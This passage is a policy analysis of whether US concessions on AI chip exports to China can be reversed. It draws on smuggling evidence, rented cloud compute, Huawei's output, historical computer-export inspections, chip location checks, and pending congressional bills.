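ZTE's settlement has lasted partly because the company still needs American parts, which Washington could cut off again. A Chinese company that has already received AI chips faces a weaker threat, because if BIS revoked the licence, it would stop only future deliveries, and the chips the company already has would keep working.

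The older bargains had other conditions that helped them last and that chip concessions lack. In the table, a feature strengthens a chip concession if it gives both sides something to lose when the bargain ends, or helps each see whether the other is complying. A feature weakens the concession if it lets the buyer take the benefit and then ignore its promises.

| Feature | ZTE's parts | Satellites for launch in China | Reactors | AI chips | Effect on a chip concession |
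|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for continuing supply | Constant | New licence for each launch | Fuel, parts and service for decades | Only to expand or replace | Weakens |
| Number and location | Many parts, one monitored company | One at a time, under guard | Few and fixed | Very many, easy to resell | Weakens |
| Use from another country | Unimportant | Normal | Unimportant | Easy over a network | Mixed |
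| Telling civil from military use | Hard | Hard | Inspectors can measure the fuel | Very hard | Weakens |
| Chinese substitutes | Slow to develop | European parts, Chinese designs | China learned to build the reactor | Few, and years behind | Strengthens for now |
| Loss of value with age | Moderate | Slow for engineering knowledge | Very slow | Fast | Mixed |

### What the buyer keeps when supply stops

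A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so when the United States stopped supplying Tarapur, India had to get French fuel to keep the station running. AI chips, by contrast, need only electricity and cooling. An owner cut off from Nvidia would lose official repairs and new software, but the old software would still run, and engineers could take spare parts from broken servers. The closest older case is the Kama truck plant, which kept making trucks after Washington stopped supplying it.

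Suppose that a Chinese company receives 100,000 H200s during 2026, and BIS revokes the licence on the last day of the year. The company keeps all 100,000 chips. If 5 percent of the working chips fail each year and the company cannot replace them, it still has about 81,500 after four years.

Their importance shrinks much faster than their number. Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, and an H200 counts as roughly one because it has the same processor as the H100. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast in October 2026 that the computing power available to Chinese AI companies would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later (정, 2026, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). That is growth of 1.91 times a year. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) cites a world total of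 about 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. The table applies the Chinese growth rate to that total.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | World total, in millions of H100-equivalents | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 38 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 90,250 | 73 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 85,700 | 140 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 81,500 | 268 | 0.03% |

The real shares are probably smaller. King's total dates from May 2026, and the American stock seems to be growing faster than China's. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, projects in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) that the American lead will keep widening until 2027.

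The same example looks worse for the seller if one counts how much computing the buyer gets. The buyer has an average of 50,000 chips during the delivery year, which gives it 50,000 chip-years of computing. Over the next four years it gets about 362,000 more chip-years, so 88 percent of the computing takes place after the licence has ended. Dividing each later year's computing by the growth in total computing power since the delivery year, to allow for ageing, reduces the later total to about 95,000 chip-years. That is still nearly twice what the buyer got while the licence was in force.

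The Institute for Progress found that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, so four years is a reasonable period to use. The H200 came out in late 2024. If it follows the same pattern, the buyer could train frontier models on it for about two years after the cut-off, and run finished models on it for longer.

### Finding and inspecting the chips

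AI servers are harder to keep track of than the reactors and satellites in the older bargains. China has four Westinghouse reactors of the type it ordered in 2007, and their locations are known. American guards controlled who could approach a satellite before launch. A server with eight AI chips fits in a van, and its buyer can resell it without the licensing officer knowing who has it.

The evidence of smuggling is now strong, although the quantities are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, ran simulations based on indictments and investigative journalism. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In one American indictment, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel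 and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be about 770,000 chips if they were all GB300s, at 140 kilowatts per 72-chip server.

Customs records are further evidence of this. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold difference in recorded server trade is hard to dismiss.

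A large cluster is easier to find than a single server. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers. Such images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips were imported under licence, smuggled or made in China. Tracking devices might help, but nothing comparable to nuclear safeguards exists for chips today.

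### Chips that China rents

In August 2026 the Chinese magazine Caijing reported, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, that Chinese AI companies commonly compromised by training models in South-East Asian data centres and running them in China. American rules at the time mostly allowed this, but a company could break the law if it was on the Entity List, hid its owners or moved the chips to China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on GB300 chips in Thailand.

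Before the November rule on remote access, the IFP forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reported. ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, reports that the institute added together Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity. Rented capacity would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027, or 32 percent of the 8.8 million total. American-designed chips, in China or abroad, would make up about 65 percent of the total.

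The smuggling figure needs more caution. According to 정, the same October report put the shares in 2026 at about 24 percent rented and 22 percent smuggled. Twenty-two percent of 4.6 million is about a million H100-equivalents, but 7 percent of 8.8 million is about 620,000. If both figures are right, the stock of smuggled chips would have to shrink by more than a third in a year, which is unlikely unless many broke down or went out of use. Perhaps the 7 percent covers only newly smuggled chips, or the press reports compared different measures.

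Nobody has a firm count of rented chips either, because cloud companies do not publish one. King could only narrow the range to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the same four sources as the IFP to get a total of about 2.8 million, well below the IFP's 4.6 million. Both totals are based mainly on the chips' calculating speed, which reveals little about their memory or software.

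Renting compute can undermine a bargain over chip sales. If Washington revokes a licence but leaves renting open, the buyer can move its work to rented chips in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested in May that the government might have left this route open on purpose, because it let American officials observe Chinese technology companies, kept customers for American cloud services and preserved leverage for later. BIS could already attach conditions to chip exports, but it had fewer ways to act against data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export.

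The leverage argument has some force, because a government can withdraw rented computing power more completely than chips it has let a buyer own. Within two weeks of the November rule, the Chinese company Zhipu was reportedly struggling to develop a model it had meant to release that month. Moonshot expected that losing overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its main models from six months to a year or more. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 정. A bargain about renting would therefore leave Washington with a stronger threat than a bargain about sales, although the Chinese customer would keep any model it had finished training.

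### One chip, many uses

Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium enters a reactor and what leaves it, but computing leaves no comparable physical record. An H200 can run a shopping assistant by day and simulate a missile's flight at night, and an inspector who visits at noon will see an ordinary server. A promise to use chips only for civil purposes is therefore hard to check, even when the inspector knows where the chips are.

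The Soviet army's use of Kama trucks raised the same problem, but trucks in Afghanistan were at least visible.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China. Universities bought some of the chips, and most of the buying institutions that Kondi traced had ties to the government or the defence industry. Public records probably exaggerate that share, since a state university is more likely than a private company to leave a record of what it buys. But a promise of civil use means least from buyers such as universities with defence contracts, because the same laboratory may do both civil and military work.

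Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks the military danger is overstated. He argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the leading Chinese AI companies are private and civilian, that most uses of AI in China are civil, and that no military has yet gained a decisive capability from an advanced generative model. Some in Washington do not accept that these companies are purely civilian. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models with an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force.

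Triolo may well be right about most of the computing, but that does not make an end-use promise reliable, because military work might need only a small part of a large stock. If 5 percent of the 100,000 chips in the example went to weapons research, the army would have 5,000 H200s while 95 percent of the use would still be civil.

### How good are China's own chips?

A concession is stronger when the buyer has no good substitute, because the buyer has more to lose if supply stops. Here AI chips are more like the parts that ZTE could not replace in 2018 than the tractors that Moscow could buy from Komatsu.

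Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The estimate includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Other estimates are similar. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June 2026 that the IFP expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the 6.89 million expected from the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei's output would double from 2 million chips in 2026 to 4 million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from 4 to 2 percent of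 Nvidia's, because Nvidia was growing faster. Feith and the council both favour controls, but Epoch AI reached much the same result from the supply of memory.

The chips are also less powerful. By Feith's figures, Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind through 2030. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Inner Mongolian site, one of China's largest, has roughly 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

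There are signs of faster progress. Huawei said in September that its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. This is presumably the chip the Institute for Progress meant when it wrote that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027. The Chinese government has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese (James 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*), although local factories may not be able to make enough of them by 2028.

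The IFP estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. It attributed the small gap partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies may therefore be able to cope with losing American chips better than the production figures suggest.

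### Does relief slow the switch to Chinese chips?

Triolo argues that the controls sped up China's investment in its own chips and tools. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after the H20 reversal of July 2025, gives two reasons to doubt that relaxing the controls would slow that investment. Chinese developers had just spent three years learning that Washington could cut them off, and a partial concession would not make them forget it. Washington was also moving towards a sliding scale, on which it would allow exports of better American chips as Chinese ones improved, and this gave Beijing a further reason to support Huawei's chip development.

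The second reason reverses the usual case for sales. Under a fixed limit, Chinese customers gain from a better Huawei chip only if they buy it, but under a sliding scale they gain even if they keep buying from Nvidia.

In the short run, granting or refusing relief may not change Huawei's output much, because the memory shortage limits it however many orders it receives. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease towards 2030, and by then lost orders could matter more.

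A prolonged halt in American supply could also help Huawei by making Chinese companies adapt their software to its chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites analysts who said that companies which had planned to run models on H200s were having to revise their plans, and that Chinese chips could already handle many of those tasks. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so it is likely to play down the harm from the halt. But the claim about Chinese chips is plausible for running finished models, which is less demanding than training them.

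Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 compare the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, the United States has five times as much when Chinese chip production grows slowly and three times as much when it grows well. If Washington enforces strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales, the United States has 17 times or five times as much. Strict controls therefore widen the American lead much more if Chinese production grows slowly, so a negotiator deciding what a chip licence is worth has to guess how well that production will grow.

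### What carries over from the older bargains

The United States has a stronger position in AI chips than it had in most of the goods it bargained over with Moscow, which other countries could often supply. King reports that American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and Chinese companies that want the best chips have no comparable supplier. Because supply is so concentrated, a promise of future chips is valuable and a threat to withhold them is serious.

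Presidents still listen to exporters who lobby for their sales. Trump pressed Nvidia to bring Jensen Huang back as chief executive within weeks of his resignation, and Nvidia did so. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing would see this as proof that Trump "believes in tech exports to China".

A powerful exporter can also make the conditions of a concession harder to enforce. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, after the scandal over Huang made the case public. If those reports are right, Nvidia's influence weakened the checks on the buyer's promises.

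Executive rules are as easy to reverse as ever. BIS restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025 and had still not published a corresponding rule more than three months later, so the administration had little to undo when it changed its mind. The administration can tighten controls just as easily, which is a risk for the buyer. On 29 November 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

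### Is a chip concession cheap because chips age?

Someone who favours licensing could argue that although Washington cannot take chips back, within a few years it may not need to. The share of the world's computing power held in 100,000 H200s halves in about a year. The knowledge passed on in earlier cases lasts much longer. The Chinese companies that Westinghouse taught to build a reactor will still know how in 2050, and China keeps what it learned from the engineers who explained a rocket's faults. On this view, chips are among the safer things to concede, provided that Washington keeps refusing to export the machines and knowledge for making them.

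The comparison with know-how is partly right, because giving China 100,000 H200s would be a much smaller concession than giving it the means to make them. But even a small share of total compute can matter. Washington seems to have licensed about ten times that many chips by May 2026, and a million H200s would equal more than a fifth of the compute that the IFP estimates all Chinese AI companies will have at the end of 2026.

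The results of work done on a chip can also outlast it. A company that trains a model in 2027 still has the model in 2031, and can use it to produce data or code for the next one. So the chip's ageing limits only the buyer's future use of it.

How much this matters depends partly on how quickly AI itself will change. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If that process soon gives the leading country a decisive advantage, computing power in the next two years matters far more than computing power later, and it helps little that an H200 will be obsolete in 2030. If the effects come gradually, a concession that loses most of its value in a few years gives away fairly little. Nobody can settle this from the record of satellites and reactors, because a year's delay seldom mattered so much for them.

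The ageing of chips also restores some of the leverage that Washington has over ZTE. A company that wants to stay near the frontier must buy new chips every year or two, so it has a reason to keep its promises even while its old chips still work. The threat to cut off sales works only if Chinese chips remain well behind and Beijing lets its companies depend on American ones. The production estimates suggest that the first condition will hold for several years, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports show that the second already fails.

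## Can monitoring or staged supply make a chip concession reversible?

Monitoring can show that a buyer has broken its promises, and staged supply can limit what the buyer has received by then. Neither brings back chips the buyer already has. The US government has some experience with such conditions, because it licensed powerful computers to India, Russia and China long before large AI models existed.

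### India's guarded supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that India would use it for weapons work or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. They wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. By December 1986 Washington had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The two governments signed an agreement in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had wanted a Cray XMP-24 but settled for the less powerful XMP-14.

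India's weather centre, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine in March 1989. It stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. The safeguards seem to have worked. Auerbach (1993), in an article reposted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery*, cites an Indian newspaper report that scientists had tried and failed to get access to the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles. But these safeguards covered one machine in one building. When Cray wanted to sell Israel a computer for use over an open network, an American official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

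India complied but did not get a second Cray. In November 1987 an Indian minister had told parliament that the two governments would consult regularly so that American exports kept pace with technology (Rajya Sabha 1987). Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but officials in Washington argued about its safeguards for two years, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the Indian government had spent about as much developing its own supercomputer, the Param. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had tried to buy.

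Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought this vindicated the American policy, because India at least had to do the work itself. The Param was also an imperfect substitute. A former Param engineer, by then working for Cray's partner Silicon Graphics, said that it had not run the weather centre's forecasting program accurately. Even so, Washington had shown India that complying with the conditions on one computer did not guarantee that it could buy the next.

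### A limit that rose almost a thousandfold

For most sales, Washington relied on a performance limit instead of guards. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a set limit. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, using figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Military buyers faced a lower limit between 1996 and 2000.

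| Year of change | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers were improving so fast that a fixed limit soon covered machines anyone could buy. Wagner reports in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* that a personal computer with a Pentium III processor could reach 2,630 MTOPS in 2001, which would have made it a supercomputer under the rules of 1994. Buyers could also link several smaller machines to exceed the limit without a licence.

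The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, accepted that powerful computers were spreading. But Harold Johnson of the GAO told senators in May 2000 that officials had raised the performance limit for computer exports based on what manufacturers expected to mass-produce next, not on actual sales. He said they had also never clearly explained which military uses they wanted to prevent. A negotiator who promises China chips "below the limit" will probably face the same pressure to raise it, and a later administration may enlarge the concession without getting anything more in return.

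### What happened when officials went to look

In 1997 it emerged that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute without licences. The institute's computer, made by Sun Microsystems, went back to the United States that November. Russia kept its 16 IBM computers but moved them from the laboratory to a new commercial centre after two years of negotiation. Governments can therefore sometimes reverse a delivery of computers, at least when the computers are few and their location is known.

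Congress responded by requiring the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to about 50 countries after 18 November 1997. The GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) counted the first year's results.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
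| Others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China refused all visits before June 1998, so 105 of its computers could not be checked. That month it agreed to an arrangement for visits, but 82 later shipments did not qualify because the exporters had not obtained a Chinese certificate naming the user. The arrangement was weak even for computers that did qualify. According to Johnson, China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that a Chinese ministry do the checking, let American officials attend only by invitation, and allowed no checks after a computer's first six months in the country.

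All 104 completed visits had favourable results, although an unfinished one found that two computers might have gone to a military user. A favourable result meant only that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its stated purpose. Energy Department officials told the GAO that a computer's actual use was easy to conceal. Inspectors could examine its internal data, but that would be costly and intrusive and would need experts. Commerce complained that compulsory visits took staff away from investigations, and predicted that the visits would become impossible as computers grew cheaper and more powerful.

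By January 2002 the department had a backlog of about 700 visits, some of them to computers too old to need a licence any more. A 2004 GAO report found that China still limited access, and that a buyer who failed a check could still receive new licences. That gave buyers little reason to comply.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) suggests that this has not been fixed. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks. Most exports are harmless, so the low ratio alone proves little, but BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open for months or years, and in 23 of those nobody had made the visit. Managers learned of this only from the audit. BIS has accepted the auditors' recommendations.

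### Checking a chip's location

The most discussed proposal would have chips report where they are. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is

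distance in km = 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler could not hide this by having another computer in Singapore answer, because it would not have the chip's key and would have to pass the question on to the chip.

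The method can show that a chip is near the server, but a slow response doesn't show that it is far away, since network congestion also causes delay. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, and the seller then knows only that it isn't responding and has to ask the owner for an explanation or an inspection. Someone who extracts the chip's key can also make a different machine respond in its place.

These checks would be more useful for chips sold to Malaysia than for chips licensed to China. A licensed H200 is supposed to be in China, so the checks would have to show whether the approved buyer still has it. That would require landmark servers in China, with Beijing's permission. Even then, a timing error of one millisecond would amount to 100 kilometres, so the checks could not tell ByteDance's data centre from an army laboratory across the city.

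No one seems to have publicly tested the system against large-scale attempts to cheat it. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Its member Nvidia was more confident in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressman Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. His account is good evidence that Nvidia can build the system, but not that the system would withstand a determined smuggler.

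### Reports from data centres

A data-centre operator knows who pays to use its computers and how much each customer uses, which an outside inspector would struggle to find out. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A compulsory version could require operators to identify large customers and their ultimate owners. Officials could then stop a customer's access or refuse the operator more chips.

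The obvious weakness is that operators would be reporting on the customers who pay them. A customer can also hide behind an intermediary. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. BIS had put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, but not Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ultimately served customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

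The reporters worked this out from thousands of shipping records, company documents and contracts. Their work shows that paperwork can expose a large network, but perhaps only after most of the chips have arrived. Nobody has yet tested a general duty to report on AI customers.

### Caps and instalments

A cap limits how much a government can lose if the buyer breaks the agreement, but it does not recover what is lost. The H200 cap is a share of Nvidia's American sales, so it doubles if those sales double. A fixed number of chips would avoid that, though it would permit more computing power if the chips improved. Either kind of cap can fail if chips are also smuggled in. China's quota of nine satellite launches was easier to police because everyone could see a launch. Beijing has let in so few H200s that the American cap has not really been tested.

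Instalments go further, because the buyer has to comply to receive the next batch. Suppose a Chinese company is due to receive 100,000 chips in four equal batches, three months apart, and immediately lends the first batch to a weapons laboratory. If officials find out after four months, they can still withhold half the order. If they find out after ten months, the company already has all the chips. The gap between batches therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to discover a breach. Of the 76 overdue checks that the inspector general examined more closely, 38 had been open for over a year.

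A fixed schedule also gives the buyer less reason to comply as fewer batches remain. Suppose there are four batches, each worth 10 to the buyer, and the buyer would make a single gain of 15 by breaking its promise. Cheating after the first batch would forfeit 30 in future deliveries, and cheating after the second would forfeit 20, so the buyer complies. After the third, it would forfeit only 10, so it cheats. The seller can postpone this by always having something further to offer, such as a newer chip, but then it has to keep making concessions.

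The buyer also has to trust the seller to send the next batch, and India's second Cray shows the risk. A better design might match each batch of chips to a quarter's supply of rare earths, so that neither side delivers much more than it has received. Washington and Beijing already renew their truce for short periods, but they have not tied chip deliveries to mineral deliveries. The closest test with AI chips is in the Gulf, where Washington held back the UAE's first licences until it was satisfied with the promised investment. That case shows that a supplier can make a partner wait, but it doesn't show that supplying chips in instalments would restrain a rival.

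### Renting instead of selling

Renting is the most reversible of these concessions. The company in the earlier example did 88 percent of its computing after losing its licence. If it had rented its H200s, that figure would have been zero. The operator can also reduce a customer's allowance gradually, which is difficult with chips the customer owns.

Whether Washington can cut off a customer's access to the chips depends on who runs the data centre. An American cloud company has to obey an order to disconnect a customer, but a Chinese-owned operator in Malaysia might not comply, and Washington could then only withhold new chips from it. Even a prompt disconnection would not recover models the customer had already trained. The operator also may not know what the customer is computing unless it inspects the work, which few customers would accept.

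Chinese companies have rented computing power on a large scale, and the troubles Zhipu and Moonshot had after the November 2026 rule suggest that losing access hurts them quickly. But they can prepare for a cut-off. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported such a rush a few days before the rule came out. No government has yet promised rented computing power in exchange for something and then withdrawn it when the other side defaulted.

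There is also a legal obstacle. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports. BIS therefore has no ordinary licence for them that a negotiator could grant or withdraw. The November rule controls the chips rather than the services.

### The two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to protect advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gives three options for this mechanism, none of which would switch a chip off: location checks like those described above, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certification by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips.

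The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment in the Supermicro smuggling case (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and did not require the audits to be random. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence. Commerce could choose stricter methods, but the bill would not require it to.

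The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December negotiators released the text of the annual defence act, which included the bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both houses still had to vote on the defence act.

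The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote use of controlled items and punish violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced the Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Techkoll does not list it among the three chip bills in the defence act. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. If so, a customer might avoid the law by renting under a different kind of contract.

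### Objections from chipmakers and from China

Opponents not only doubt that tracking works but also say it could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that delay checks protect privacy and do not allow government surveillance. It adds that Washington could approve more exports if it worried less about smuggling. The privacy claim is fair if the function only signs a number and returns it. Whether the function creates a security hole depends on how well the manufacturer builds it, so independent testing would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

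Some companies have supported the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which they rejected the claim that tracking would hurt sales abroad. They may well be right about Malaysia or Indonesia, where a licence could depend on tracking.

It is much less likely to be true in China. Beijing alleged that the H20 had back doors two months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. A law that openly required a tracking function would make such accusations easier to believe. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether a chip that responds to an American server might one day be shut down remotely. Supporters can reply that measuring the delay in a chip's response does not require an off switch, and that the manufacturer could publish the code for inspection. But a later update could change that code, and Beijing would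 have little reason to trust the company that wrote it.

An off switch is also the one feature that would make a sale truly reversible. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless the seller sends a new code every few months, which would make the sale something like a lease. But the more effectively Washington can take back a concession, the less it is worth to China. An off switch would confirm Beijing's suspicion about hidden controls, and Chinese companies would have to plan for every American chip failing during a crisis.

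### Which missing conditions would the measures supply?

Instalments and renting would both make the buyer depend on continuing supply again, and renting would do so more completely. Location checks would help Washington track chips in third countries, and reports from data centres would help it identify who is using them. A cap would do none of these things, but it would reduce the harm from going without them.

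No measure would reliably distinguish civil from military computing. The guards around India's Cray came closest, by controlling who could use it. An American cloud company could exercise similar control by renting only to customers it had investigated, but it could not be sure what they did with the results. For a bargain with China, short rental contracts with such a company would probably give Washington the most control. They would also leave Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, a dependence Beijing was trying to avoid when it restricted the H200.
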